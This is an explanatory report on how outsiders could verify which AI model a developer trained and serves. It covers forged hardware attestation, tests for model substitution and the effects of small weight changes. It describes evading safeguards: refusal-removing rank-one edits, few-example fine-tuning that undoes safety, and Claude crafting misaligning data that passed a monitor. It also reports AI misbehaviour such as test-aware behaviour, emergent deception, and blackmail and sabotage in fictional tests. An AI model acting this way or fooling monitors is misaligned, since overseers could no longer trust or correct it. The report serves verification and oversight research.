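In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own virtual machine on an Intel server and made it pass attestation as a different, trusted one. A dishonest developer could use this to serve one model while the hardware attested to another. Intel's stronger optional memory protection did not prevent the attack. The $159 figure excludes research and labour, but the team published its designs, so others need not repeat that work.

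XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD servers that lets whoever runs the server forge valid attestation reports using only software. Because the attack needs no physical access, guards and locked cabinets would not stop the company that operates the machine from carrying it out.

The chipmakers mostly replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not list Battering RAM or WireTap, a similar attack, in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended a stronger encryption mode on newer chips against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised those who rely on a platform to understand how well its owner protects it physically. Intel kept the same position after the TEE.fail attack (*TEE.fail*, 2025). Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that AMD planned no fix, and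 that NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. SecurityWeek reported that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw behind Battering RAM.

This answer is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts that company's physical security, but it is a poor one for a regulator, because the developer under suspicion may own the building where the servers are kept.

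Firmware flaws are easier to fix. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Intel published TDX flaws it had found with Google, one of which could lead to full compromise. In August, Intel (2026) issued another advisory, rated high severity, and updates for the trusted firmware that runs TDX. Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* describes a flaw in many AMD processors that lets an attacker with privileged access to the computer get a credential for a false attestation key. This would undermine a system like AICert on an affected machine. AMD has been working with motherboard makers on updates since May 2026.

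Verifiers can refuse statements from machines with outdated firmware, but statements signed before anyone knew of a flaw are harder to judge. If a developer fine-tuned a model in July and Intel disclosed a flaw in August, the July entry may be genuine or forged, and the signature looks the same either way. The developer could settle the question by repeating the fine-tuning on an updated machine, if it is short and reproducible.

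An update can also remove a protection. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that AMD firmware had silently switched off memory encryption on some consumer processors. AMD promised to restore it in July after users complained, according to *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026). AI data centres don't use these chips, but the case is a good reason to measure firmware at every start instead of assuming that earlier settings still apply.

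Software packages are at the top of the stack. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system and found that they depended on 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code. Early in 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of one such project, LiteLLM, which programmers use to connect to models from many companies. The release stole cloud credentials and other secrets. The attackers needed no access to the victims' machines because they had compromised a component that LiteLLM's developers used to build and publish the software.

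A TEE would not have stopped this, because it would have hashed the backdoored package correctly, and the attestation would have passed if the verifier had approved that release. Investigators could still have used the hash afterwards to search the record for every model whose training or serving software included the package.

Even a genuine attestation may come from the wrong machine. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A user can verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly send encrypted data to a compromised one, because the protocol proves which software is running but not where. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected the system that Meta uses for private AI processing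 in WhatsApp. A user who successfully checks the machine running a released model therefore has no guarantee that the same machine produced the answer.

### Careless companies, dishonest companies and states

These failures matter less if the company is careless rather than dishonest. A careless company wouldn't attempt the attacks above, but it might deploy the wrong checkpoint, mix up two audit reports or forget to record a late change. Schnabl and colleagues point out that their system catches such mistakes. The company may not need a TEE for this, though, because deployment software that refuses to serve a model whose hash is missing from the record would catch most of the same errors for much less money.

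A dishonest company can easily afford $159. If it owns its servers, it also has the physical access and control over software that the attacks require. For jobs as short as those in the four-entry record, it would need to compromise only one server, which could sign every entry.

The company's main difficulty would be secrecy, because several engineers would have to know. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would probably be effective. A developer that rented its computers would also have a harder time, because it couldn't open the servers without help from the cloud company or one of its technicians. Collusion is more plausible if the cloud company has invested in the developer. A company that makes both chips and models would be using its own hardware to vouch for its own models.

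Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same step on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. A forger would then have to defeat all of them to satisfy everyone. The drawback is that every machine would hold the weights and test questions, so breaking one TEE would be enough to leak them.

A state has more ways to attack trusted hardware than a company does. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that an attacker might plant a device while a server is in transit, or that a government might compel access to the hardware. A state could also pressure a chipmaker within its borders. Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a state adversary.

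A government that wants to evade a treaty could also easily afford laboratory attacks. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (September 2026) described how a security team recovered a secret from a microcontroller with several built-in defences. The work took about $250,000 of equipment, roughly 1,600 times the price of the parts for DDRop, and damaged the chip's packaging.

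### Guarding the machine

Supporters of hardware attestation can accept all this and propose to guard the machines as well. Scher and Thiergart discuss several measures, and note that more physical access can often make up for immature technology. They answer different adversaries:

| Safeguard | Careless company | Dishonest company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with current updates | Enough | Enough only if someone else controls the servers | Not enough |
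| Inspections and cameras | Not needed | Good against added hardware | Good only with constant access |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Not needed | Good against physical attacks | Some help, but a laboratory might defeat them |
| Secure add-on processors | Not needed | Good if the developer doesn't control them | Some help if both sides trust the design |
| Mutually trusted data centres | Not needed | Usually excessive | The best answer, but the hardest to build |

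Inspections could begin at once. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could also open servers and look for devices that don't belong. An annual visit would achieve little, because someone can install DDRop's board in minutes and could presumably remove it just as fast, so the cameras would also have to cover the servers between visits.

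Tamper-evident enclosures would reduce the need to watch servers constantly. An inspector seals the server and later checks whether anyone has opened it. The enclosure has to cover the memory modules as well as the processor, because the Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop attacks all targeted the connection between the two. Some manufacturers are instead building tamper resistance into the chip. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal processors, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These are meant for security-critical systems, and a frontier developer would need the same protection in the processors that train and serve its models.

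A secure add-on processor, installed beside the AI chip to monitor it, could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the job the developer declared, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In one family of designs, known as FlexHEG, an enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An add-on processor might detect a false record even after an attacker had broken the AI chip's own TEE, because the two would have separate keys. But the add-on processor's firmware needs the same scrutiny as Intel's and AMD's.

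Mutually trusted data centres are mainly for rival states, because neither would accept hardware that the other had built and guarded alone. Both would have to inspect the construction, equipment and software. The site could be small if they used it only to check a model's last few changes.

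## The case for testing the released system instead

Signed records, replays and hardware attestations all help establish where a model came from. An alternative is to ignore the model's origin and test the system the public uses, since that is the system that can help or harm people.

GPT-5.5 shows the appeal of testing the released system. The UK AI Security Institute broke through the model's safeguards and then couldn't verify the repaired version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he accepted that it might be. A perfect record of the weights wouldn't have settled whether it was safe, because OpenAI had repaired the safeguards around the model.

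### Freezing the model

Under a freeze, the developer stops changing the model before testing starts and releases exactly what the evaluators tested. Outsiders then need to compare only two hashes, without checking the chain of entries between them. The freeze must also cover the system prompt, filters and serving software for the results to apply to the whole released system.

The main drawback is delay, because every repair means starting the evaluation again. At the EU code's minimum of 20 business days per evaluation, a model that needed two repairs would spend at least 60 business days, or 12 weeks, in testing. A developer might leave a minor fault unrepaired to avoid that delay.

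A freeze also lasts only until the next update. OpenAI's August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have needed a new round of testing.

### Testing what users get

Evaluators can instead repeat their tests on the public system after the developer has made its late changes, as SecureBio planned to do for GPT-5.5. These tests cover the prompt, filters and tools as well as the weights, and anyone with an account can run some of them.

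Testing after launch finds problems only once people are using the system, and if the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back. Evaluators with ordinary accounts also get the same refusals as customers, so they still need a helpful-only version to measure dangerous abilities. They then have to trust the developer's account of how that version relates to the released model.

Repeating every test is expensive, so it helps to check first whether the public interface still serves the model that evaluators tested. An interface may not serve the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Most research on such checks covers companies that host or resell other developers' models, but evaluators can use the same methods to check a developer.

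### Comparing answers

Asking a model its name is a poor check, because a system prompt can change the name it gives. Comparing individual answers doesn't work either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several hosting services and to their own copies of the same models, with random word choice switched off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

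An auditor could repeat a standard benchmark, but small changes barely affect the score. Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% on MMLU for Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for a copy quantized to 8 bits. A dishonest company could also recognise well-known questions and send them to the genuine model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text of many answers at once. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to the public interface (A) and to a trusted copy of the model (B), and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. She then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

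```
distance = agreement within A + agreement within B − 2 × agreement between A and B
```

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources agree at 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. The auditor then compares the trusted copy with itself many times to see how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied this test to 31 endpoints, each one company's interface to one Llama model. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

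A company can weaken the test by using the substitute for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor instead takes one answer to each prompt from the interface and ranks it among typically 100 answers from a trusted copy, by how likely the trusted model was to write it. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

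Even companies that serve the right model choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A strict test would flag many of these companies, and loosening it would let real substitutions through. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by how they change the answers. A setting shifts all the answers slightly, while an occasional substitute adds a few that the claimed model would almost never write. The software calculates how improbable each of 200 answers is under the claimed model, corrects for the temperature and counts the outliers. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model.

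The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which is also the one most like an earlier checkpoint. When this release answered 10% of requests, Mei and colleagues detected one host's version 33% of the time from short answers and 69% of the time from long ones, but they never detected the version on the developer's own platform from 200 long answers. A developer that swapped models would probably do so for every user, which should be easier to detect, but even when the developer's version answered 25% of requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

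Very short answers can also identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for random choices such as a colour or a number from 1 to 100. The answers were not random, and the biases differed between models. When asked for a number in English, Qwen3-Max chose 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, matched an open Qwen model as closely as two samples from one model usually match each other. Bruckner presents this match as a statistical finding, not an accusation of fraud. The reported error rates measure how well the test distinguishes different models, so they are a poor guide to how well it would distinguish two checkpoints of one model.

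### Watching for small changes

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens as well as the text. These probabilities carry much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and averages the logarithms of the probabilities. It then compares the averages from two periods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

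Low-rank fine-tuning, which a developer might use for a late repair, is harder to detect. In a model with half a billion weights, 256 low-rank steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they couldn't confirm. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method also depends on the provider's cooperation, because it needs the endpoint to return probabilities, and only 23% of those they reached on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did so.

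*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. The auditor looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the temperature at zero, the interface should always return the likelier token, but tiny rounding differences make it switch between the two. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens disappears from the answers. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later sends each prompt three more times to check for a change.

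In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI had announced one of them in its public change log, saying it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a larger one.

### Rechecking a sample of answers

A verifier who has the weights can check individual tokens, which is a better test than comparing statistics. Serving software typically chooses each token by scoring every candidate, adding a random number generated from a seed to each score, and picking the highest total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider share this seed so that the verifier can run the model over a sample of finished answers with the same random numbers. She should get the same token more than 98% of the time. Where the tokens differ, she measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for hers.

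This makes it hard for a dishonest provider to cheat. Adjusting the temperature could fool a simpler test based on the average probability of the provider's tokens, but it didn't work here. In another version of the method, the provider also sends compressed values from inside the model, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization.

Outsiders can't use the method directly to check a closed model, because they don't have its weights. Signed records don't confirm that users get the model named in the last entry, but an inspector working inside the developer's data centre could use the method to help check this.

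The table compares these tests. Accuracy is the chance that a test scores a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Test | Amount of text needed | Result | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 answers from each source | Caught a median of 77.4% of quantized or watermarked models | Weak on 16-bit copies and partial substitution |
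| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | One answer per prompt, plus 100 from a trusted copy | Caught none of the 10% substitutions in a later comparison using 200 prompts | Unreliable on 8-bit copies |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 answers | Caught 10% substitution 99% of the time in the median case | Missed one host's version of the previous release |
| Bruckner | 120 to 600 one-word answers | 10.6% error with 120 answers, 7.3% with 600 | Excludes models that must reason before answering |
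| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 10 single tokens from each version | 91.5% accuracy | Needs token probabilities; weak on low-rank changes |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 15 single tokens | 90% accuracy | Found no near-ties on about a quarter of endpoints; fails if reasoning is hidden |
| Karvonen and colleagues | About 300 tokens | Over 99.9% accuracy for 4-bit quantization | Needs the weights, and usually the seed |

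Evaluators without access to a closed model's weights could save answers from the checkpoint they test and compare them with the public system's answers after launch. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference answers can come from the same interface at an earlier date. This would be a cheap way to check whether the model had been frozen, provided the settings and system prompt were the same both times. However, hidden reasoning is a serious obstacle because it rules out the cheapest text-only methods for many of the most capable models.

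An alarm adds little if the developer has already admitted to late changes. Like a mismatched hash, it shows that something differs but not whether the difference matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how far apart two versions' answers were and how much their scores differed on a programming test. Finding out whether a change is harmful requires testing for the harm.

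### How many prompts a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a harmful behaviour appears in a fraction p of test prompts. The chance of missing it in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that has to fall to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

p = 0.1         n ≈ 30
p = 0.001       n ≈ 3,000
p = 0.00001     n ≈ 300,000
```

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 prompts can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In a service with ten million conversations a day, there could still be up to 10,000 failures daily.

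Showing that a rare behaviour has become more common takes even more work. Evaluators would need roughly 23,500 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level. That may be practical for short questions that a computer can grade, but much less so for tasks that take an AI agent hours.

The calculation assumes random prompts, but experts don't search at random. The UK institute found its jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Skilled testers can find some rare failures far sooner than the calculation suggests, although they can't estimate how many they missed.

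Neither approach works well against a behaviour that somebody has hidden. If a backdoor opens only when the prompt contains a particular six-digit code, a tester trying codes at random would need about three million prompts. If the trigger were a secret sentence, random testing would be hopeless. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Apollo suspected of GPT-6 Astra, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of evaluation is still young, so many important properties may remain hard to verify even when everyone agrees on which model to test.

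### Time, repairs and access

A thorough evaluation takes weeks of expert work. If a developer updated its model every month and METR spent three weeks on each version, as it did on GPT-5, evaluating that one model would take 36 weeks a year.

Requiring a new test before every change can also make users less safe. If attackers are already using a jailbreak, holding back the repair until evaluators have checked it gives the attackers more time. A sensible rule would let the developer release urgent repairs first and have them tested afterwards, but until then the public would be using a system that nobody outside the company had tested.

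Outsiders can't test a system if a company uses it only internally and gives them no access. METR, which runs pre-release tests itself, argued in January 2025 that such testing is not enough on its own to manage the risks. A test at launch would come too late to prevent the damage a model can do before release if someone steals it, if staff misuse it, or if it acts against the company's wishes while in use inside the company.

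Transformer raises a different problem, that companies have no obligation to act on what the evaluators find. Neither better tests nor better records would change that.

### What a record adds to testing

Supporters of records can reply that a record lets reviewers look for problems that testers are unlikely to find. A backdoor that takes millions of prompts to trigger might be visible in the 5,000 training examples used for a late repair, if the developer lets someone read them. A record could also cover models the company never releases, as long as someone outside the company has the right to inspect the entries.

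A record can also reduce the amount of retesting needed. With the four-entry record, evaluators could start by repeating their tests of refusals and of the unsafe behaviour that the developer repaired, because the repair might have failed or made the model refuse harmless requests. They could then run tasks that need precise calculation, which quantization is most likely to affect. To check the file conversion, they might only need to confirm that the model's outputs were unchanged. Without the record, they would have to repeat every test or guess which ones to repeat.

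This saving depends on side effects staying close to the intended change, and they don't always. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples, the model also began to continue Wikipedia articles differently. Their test detected the difference more than half the time after a single pass through the training data, though it couldn't show whether the new text was worse.

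## Does a small change to a model mean a small change in behaviour?

A limit on changes to the weights is useful only if a slightly changed model behaves much as it did before. This is usually true of the ordinary changes developers make before a release. But it can't be guaranteed mathematically, and researchers have deliberately produced large changes in behaviour with tiny changes to the weights.

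### What mathematics can guarantee

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If the developer changes the matrix by ΔW, the result changes by ΔW times x, which can't be larger than this:

```
‖ΔW·x‖  ≤  ‖ΔW‖ × ‖x‖
```

In this formula, ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch an input. It never exceeds the distance that a record would list, so a limit on that distance also limits the change at this layer.

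Later layers can amplify a small change. If each of 80 layers multiplies a disturbance by 1.1, the disturbance grows by a factor of 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. A disturbance that starts at 0.1% of the signal would then end up twice as large as the signal, if the signal stayed the same size. If each layer multiplied the disturbance by 0.9 instead, only about 1/4,600 of it would remain.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a bound for a simple network in which all L matrices change slightly:

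```
change in output  ≤  constant × ‖x‖ × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖)
                              × (‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖)
```

The last bracket adds up the relative changes, so it stays small if they are small. The problem is the product of the matrices' own sizes, which can be enormous in a deep network.

Even without that product, the worst-case change is large. For networks that only multiply matrices, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) shows that the bound grows roughly exponentially with the change per layer. If every matrix in an 80-layer network changes by 0.9%, the output could change by 1.009⁸⁰ − 1, or about 105% of the largest output the network could produce. The 8-bit quantization in the four-entry record changed the weights by about 0.9%. Yet when Cai and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with an 8-bit copy, the scores on a general knowledge test differed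 by 0.4 percentage points.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) sought a better guarantee in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* by training small language models with a cap on how much any difference in the input could grow on its way to the output. The cap is also relevant to weight changes, because changing an early layer's weights changes the input to later layers. With the cap below 10, a model with 145 million weights predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the cap to 10²⁶⁴.

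That worst-case number is far too pessimistic in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the model was only 160. A regulator could base a rule on a mathematical guarantee only if developers accepted much weaker models. Otherwise the rule has to be based on experiments.

### Why direction matters as well as size

Two changes of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose a layer has a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random weights, and quantization changes them by 0.9% of their overall magnitude. The rounding errors point in no particular direction, so the layer's output typically changes by about 0.9% too.

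A rank-one edit concentrates the whole change on one direction of input. Suppose someone makes one that is a ninth the size of the quantization change, or 0.1%. The output then moves by about 0.1% on average for a random input, but by √4,096 × 0.1%, or 6.4%, for an input that points exactly in the chosen direction. The edit therefore has seven times the effect of quantization on the inputs its maker cares about, and almost no effect on others. Real weights and inputs aren't random, but the example shows how a targeted edit can stay within a distance limit that ordinary quantization would exceed.

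Experiments on the layers' outputs also show that direction matters. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares two kinds of disturbance to a model's internal values, both starting at the same size. Disturbances that changed the values' direction grew 24.8 times by the final layer, while those that changed only their size grew 7.8 times. This is partly because language models repeatedly rescale their internal values to a standard size (normalization), which removes some errors in size but not errors in direction.

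The effect of changing a model's weights can depend heavily on whether the change preserves their overall scale. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the weights in one block of layers after another with random values that kept the original order from smallest to largest. When the replacements also preserved the overall scale, Llama 3.1 8B's error stayed within 1.6 times its original level with 56% of the network changed. Without that correction, changing two blocks increased the error more than 100,000-fold.

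Halving a change to a model doesn't necessarily halve its effect. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of single layers in LLaMA-2-7B. When the noise was 1% of the output's size, the model amplified it if it entered in an early layer but mostly absorbed it if it entered later. Noise of 0.01% kept growing until the final layer, wherever it entered. Jing and colleagues think the model's normalization and other nonlinear parts pull a disturbed signal back towards normal, but only when the disturbance is large enough. The 0.01% noise started 100 times smaller, so it could grow by a larger factor and still do less harm.

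Even a disturbance that changes a model's output may not matter. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) reports that slightly altering the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model can make its answers suddenly diverge. But two differently worded answers can be equally correct and safe, so evaluators care more about average scores and harmful acts than about wording.

### Small changes with large effects

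Fine-tuning a model on a few examples can undo much of its safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that weakened a model's safeguards by training it for too long on as few as ten harmless examples.

Small direct edits to a model's weights can change its behaviour substantially. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that rank-one edits to the weight matrices of 13 open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, with little damage to their other abilities. The same year, Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing a single weight from Llama-7B could leave it unable to write coherent text. Almost any test would reveal the damage to Llama-7B, but evaluators would need to test refusals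 to notice the change in the chat models.

Other small changes affect behaviour unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful or deceptive answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues later produced it in a model with 14 billion weights using a single rank-one adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has only 8,192 adjustable numbers.

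A small change to a model may cause broad misbehaviour because the model already has a general pattern for bad behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier research in which different kinds of narrow fine-tuning moved models towards a shared internal representation of misalignment. The researchers also found that the broad pattern was more stable than one limited to the trained task. This sensitivity to small changes can also help developers. In another experiment, researchers used about 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

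A rule could restrict the training data instead of the amount of change, for instance by requiring every example to pass a filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* whether data that passes a filter can still give a model unsafe capabilities.

At least one experiment has shown that training data can misalign a model even when a monitor approves the data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to create such data for a small research model, using a monitor much like Anthropic's own. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mainly by disguising the misaligned behaviour as fiction or role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided and covered only one of several defences. A developer's ordinary data would be much less likely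 to have this effect, but a dishonest developer could practise against a regulator's filter in the same way.

Checking each dataset separately can also miss behaviour that a dataset causes only in combination with another. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

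The extra training time wasn't the cause, because training equally long on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the other 100,000 lists, which were harmless, provided a contrast. When every example mentions Michael, the examples don't show whether the odd feature belongs to Michael or to number lists in general. Adding the harmless lists shows that it belongs to Michael.

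The effect also appeared with harmful traits, but it was weaker. A model trained on examples of cheating, with an instruction that invited cheating, gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under the same instruction, about the same as before training. When cheating examples made up only a fifth of a training set of the same size, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate didn't rise under a normal instruction, so evaluators who used only normal instructions would have missed the change.

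These experiments mixed the suspicious and harmless examples in one training set. It is less clear what would happen if a developer trained on them in separate rounds, with separate entries in the record. Either way, a reviewer would have to judge the data as a whole, because testing the suspicious examples alone would have found almost nothing.

### What ordinary late training does

These experiments were mostly designed to produce surprising effects. Bakman and colleagues also measured the effect of updates that weren't meant to cause harm. They gave two ordinary models a single training update on 32 harmless examples, then tested the models' safety on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. Llama 3.2 3B gave safe responses 97.5% of the time before the update and between 97.3% and 98.7% afterwards, depending on which of four sets of examples they used.

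Mistral 7B was less steady. Its safety score fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after an update on school mathematics problems, or about 33 more unsafe answers out of 500. Its scores on two other safety tests fell by no more than 2.5 points. Bakman and colleagues describe both models as stable, and they were stable compared with the deliberately fragile models. But if a developer had promised that a late update would change no safety score by more than five points, this update on harmless data would have broken the promise.

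Longer training can also have narrow effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing others for crimes in fictional tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This training used 30 million tokens but reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. Broader audits showed that training of this sort didn't reduce misbehaviour in other situations.

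The amount of training was therefore a poor guide to its effect. A very different dataset, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set despite having only 3 million tokens, a 28th as many. It also did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The two versions would look almost the same in a record that listed only the number of examples and updates.

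In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team likewise wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This supports developers' argument that a late repair leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. But it also means that a repair may improve the test score without fixing the underlying fault, so evaluators shouldn't assume that one good result extends to other situations.

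Some short training runs fix behaviour problems in ways that generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems design training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, worked on tests that the AI systems hadn't used, and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Almost any limit on computation would allow so little training, even though it significantly changed the behaviour that evaluators had measured.

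In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues mention the case to show that a company can withdraw a closed model, but it also shows that a routine update can change behaviour in ways the developer doesn't notice before release.

Quantization changes far more weights than most repairs, but usually has less effect, as the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B showed. The edit that the statistical checks missed in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* had a larger effect on its target, although it changed only one row. Evaluators need not worry much about 8-bit quantization by an honest developer, but a dishonest one could have prepared the model to misbehave once quantized, so evaluators should still test the quantized copy.

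### Which measure predicts the effect best

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made the most direct comparison of measures of change. They wanted to know why models forget old skills when they learn new ones. To find out, they trained a small network to recognise clothes and handwritten digits, then trained it further only to tell whether digits were odd or even. They repeated this many times with different methods and settings, then checked how well each measure predicted the loss of skill at recognising clothes.

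The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible answer:

```
KL = sum over all answers of  P_old × ln(P_old / P_new)

old: yes 90%, no 10%    new: yes 80%, no 20%    KL ≈ 0.04
old: yes 90%, no 10%    new: yes 50%, no 50%    KL ≈ 0.37
```

The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

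| Measure of change | Variation explained | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the answers | 0.96 | Answer probabilities from both versions |
| Total difference between the answer probabilities | 0.80 | Answer probabilities from both versions |
| Weight distance, counting the weights that mattered most to the old task more heavily | 0.58 | Both sets of weights and data from the old task |
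| Largest stretch by the change in the weights | 0.58 | Both sets of weights |
| Change in the values inside the network | 0.52 to 0.55 | Access to the inside of both versions |
| Sum of all changes to the weights | 0.34 | Both sets of weights |

Large changes to the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Bakman and colleagues' mathematics helps explain the first case. If one matrix directly follows another, a developer can double every weight in the first and halve every weight in the second without changing any of the model's answers. The KL divergence would then be zero, even though the distance between the old and new weights would be large.

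Two of the proposed limits, on rank and on the number of weights changed, did even worse. Every training method produced changes of full rank, so a limit on rank couldn't have separated them. The number of weights changed depended partly on how the computer stored them. With 16-bit numbers, many updates were too small to register, so reinforcement learning seemed to change only a few weights. With 32-bit numbers, nearly all the weights changed, but the models performed identically.

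The advantage of KL divergence is smaller in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues found that it explained 0.71 of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks, which means it explained about 0.27 of the variation. That estimate used 100 examples per model, so noise may partly account for the weak correlation, but a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

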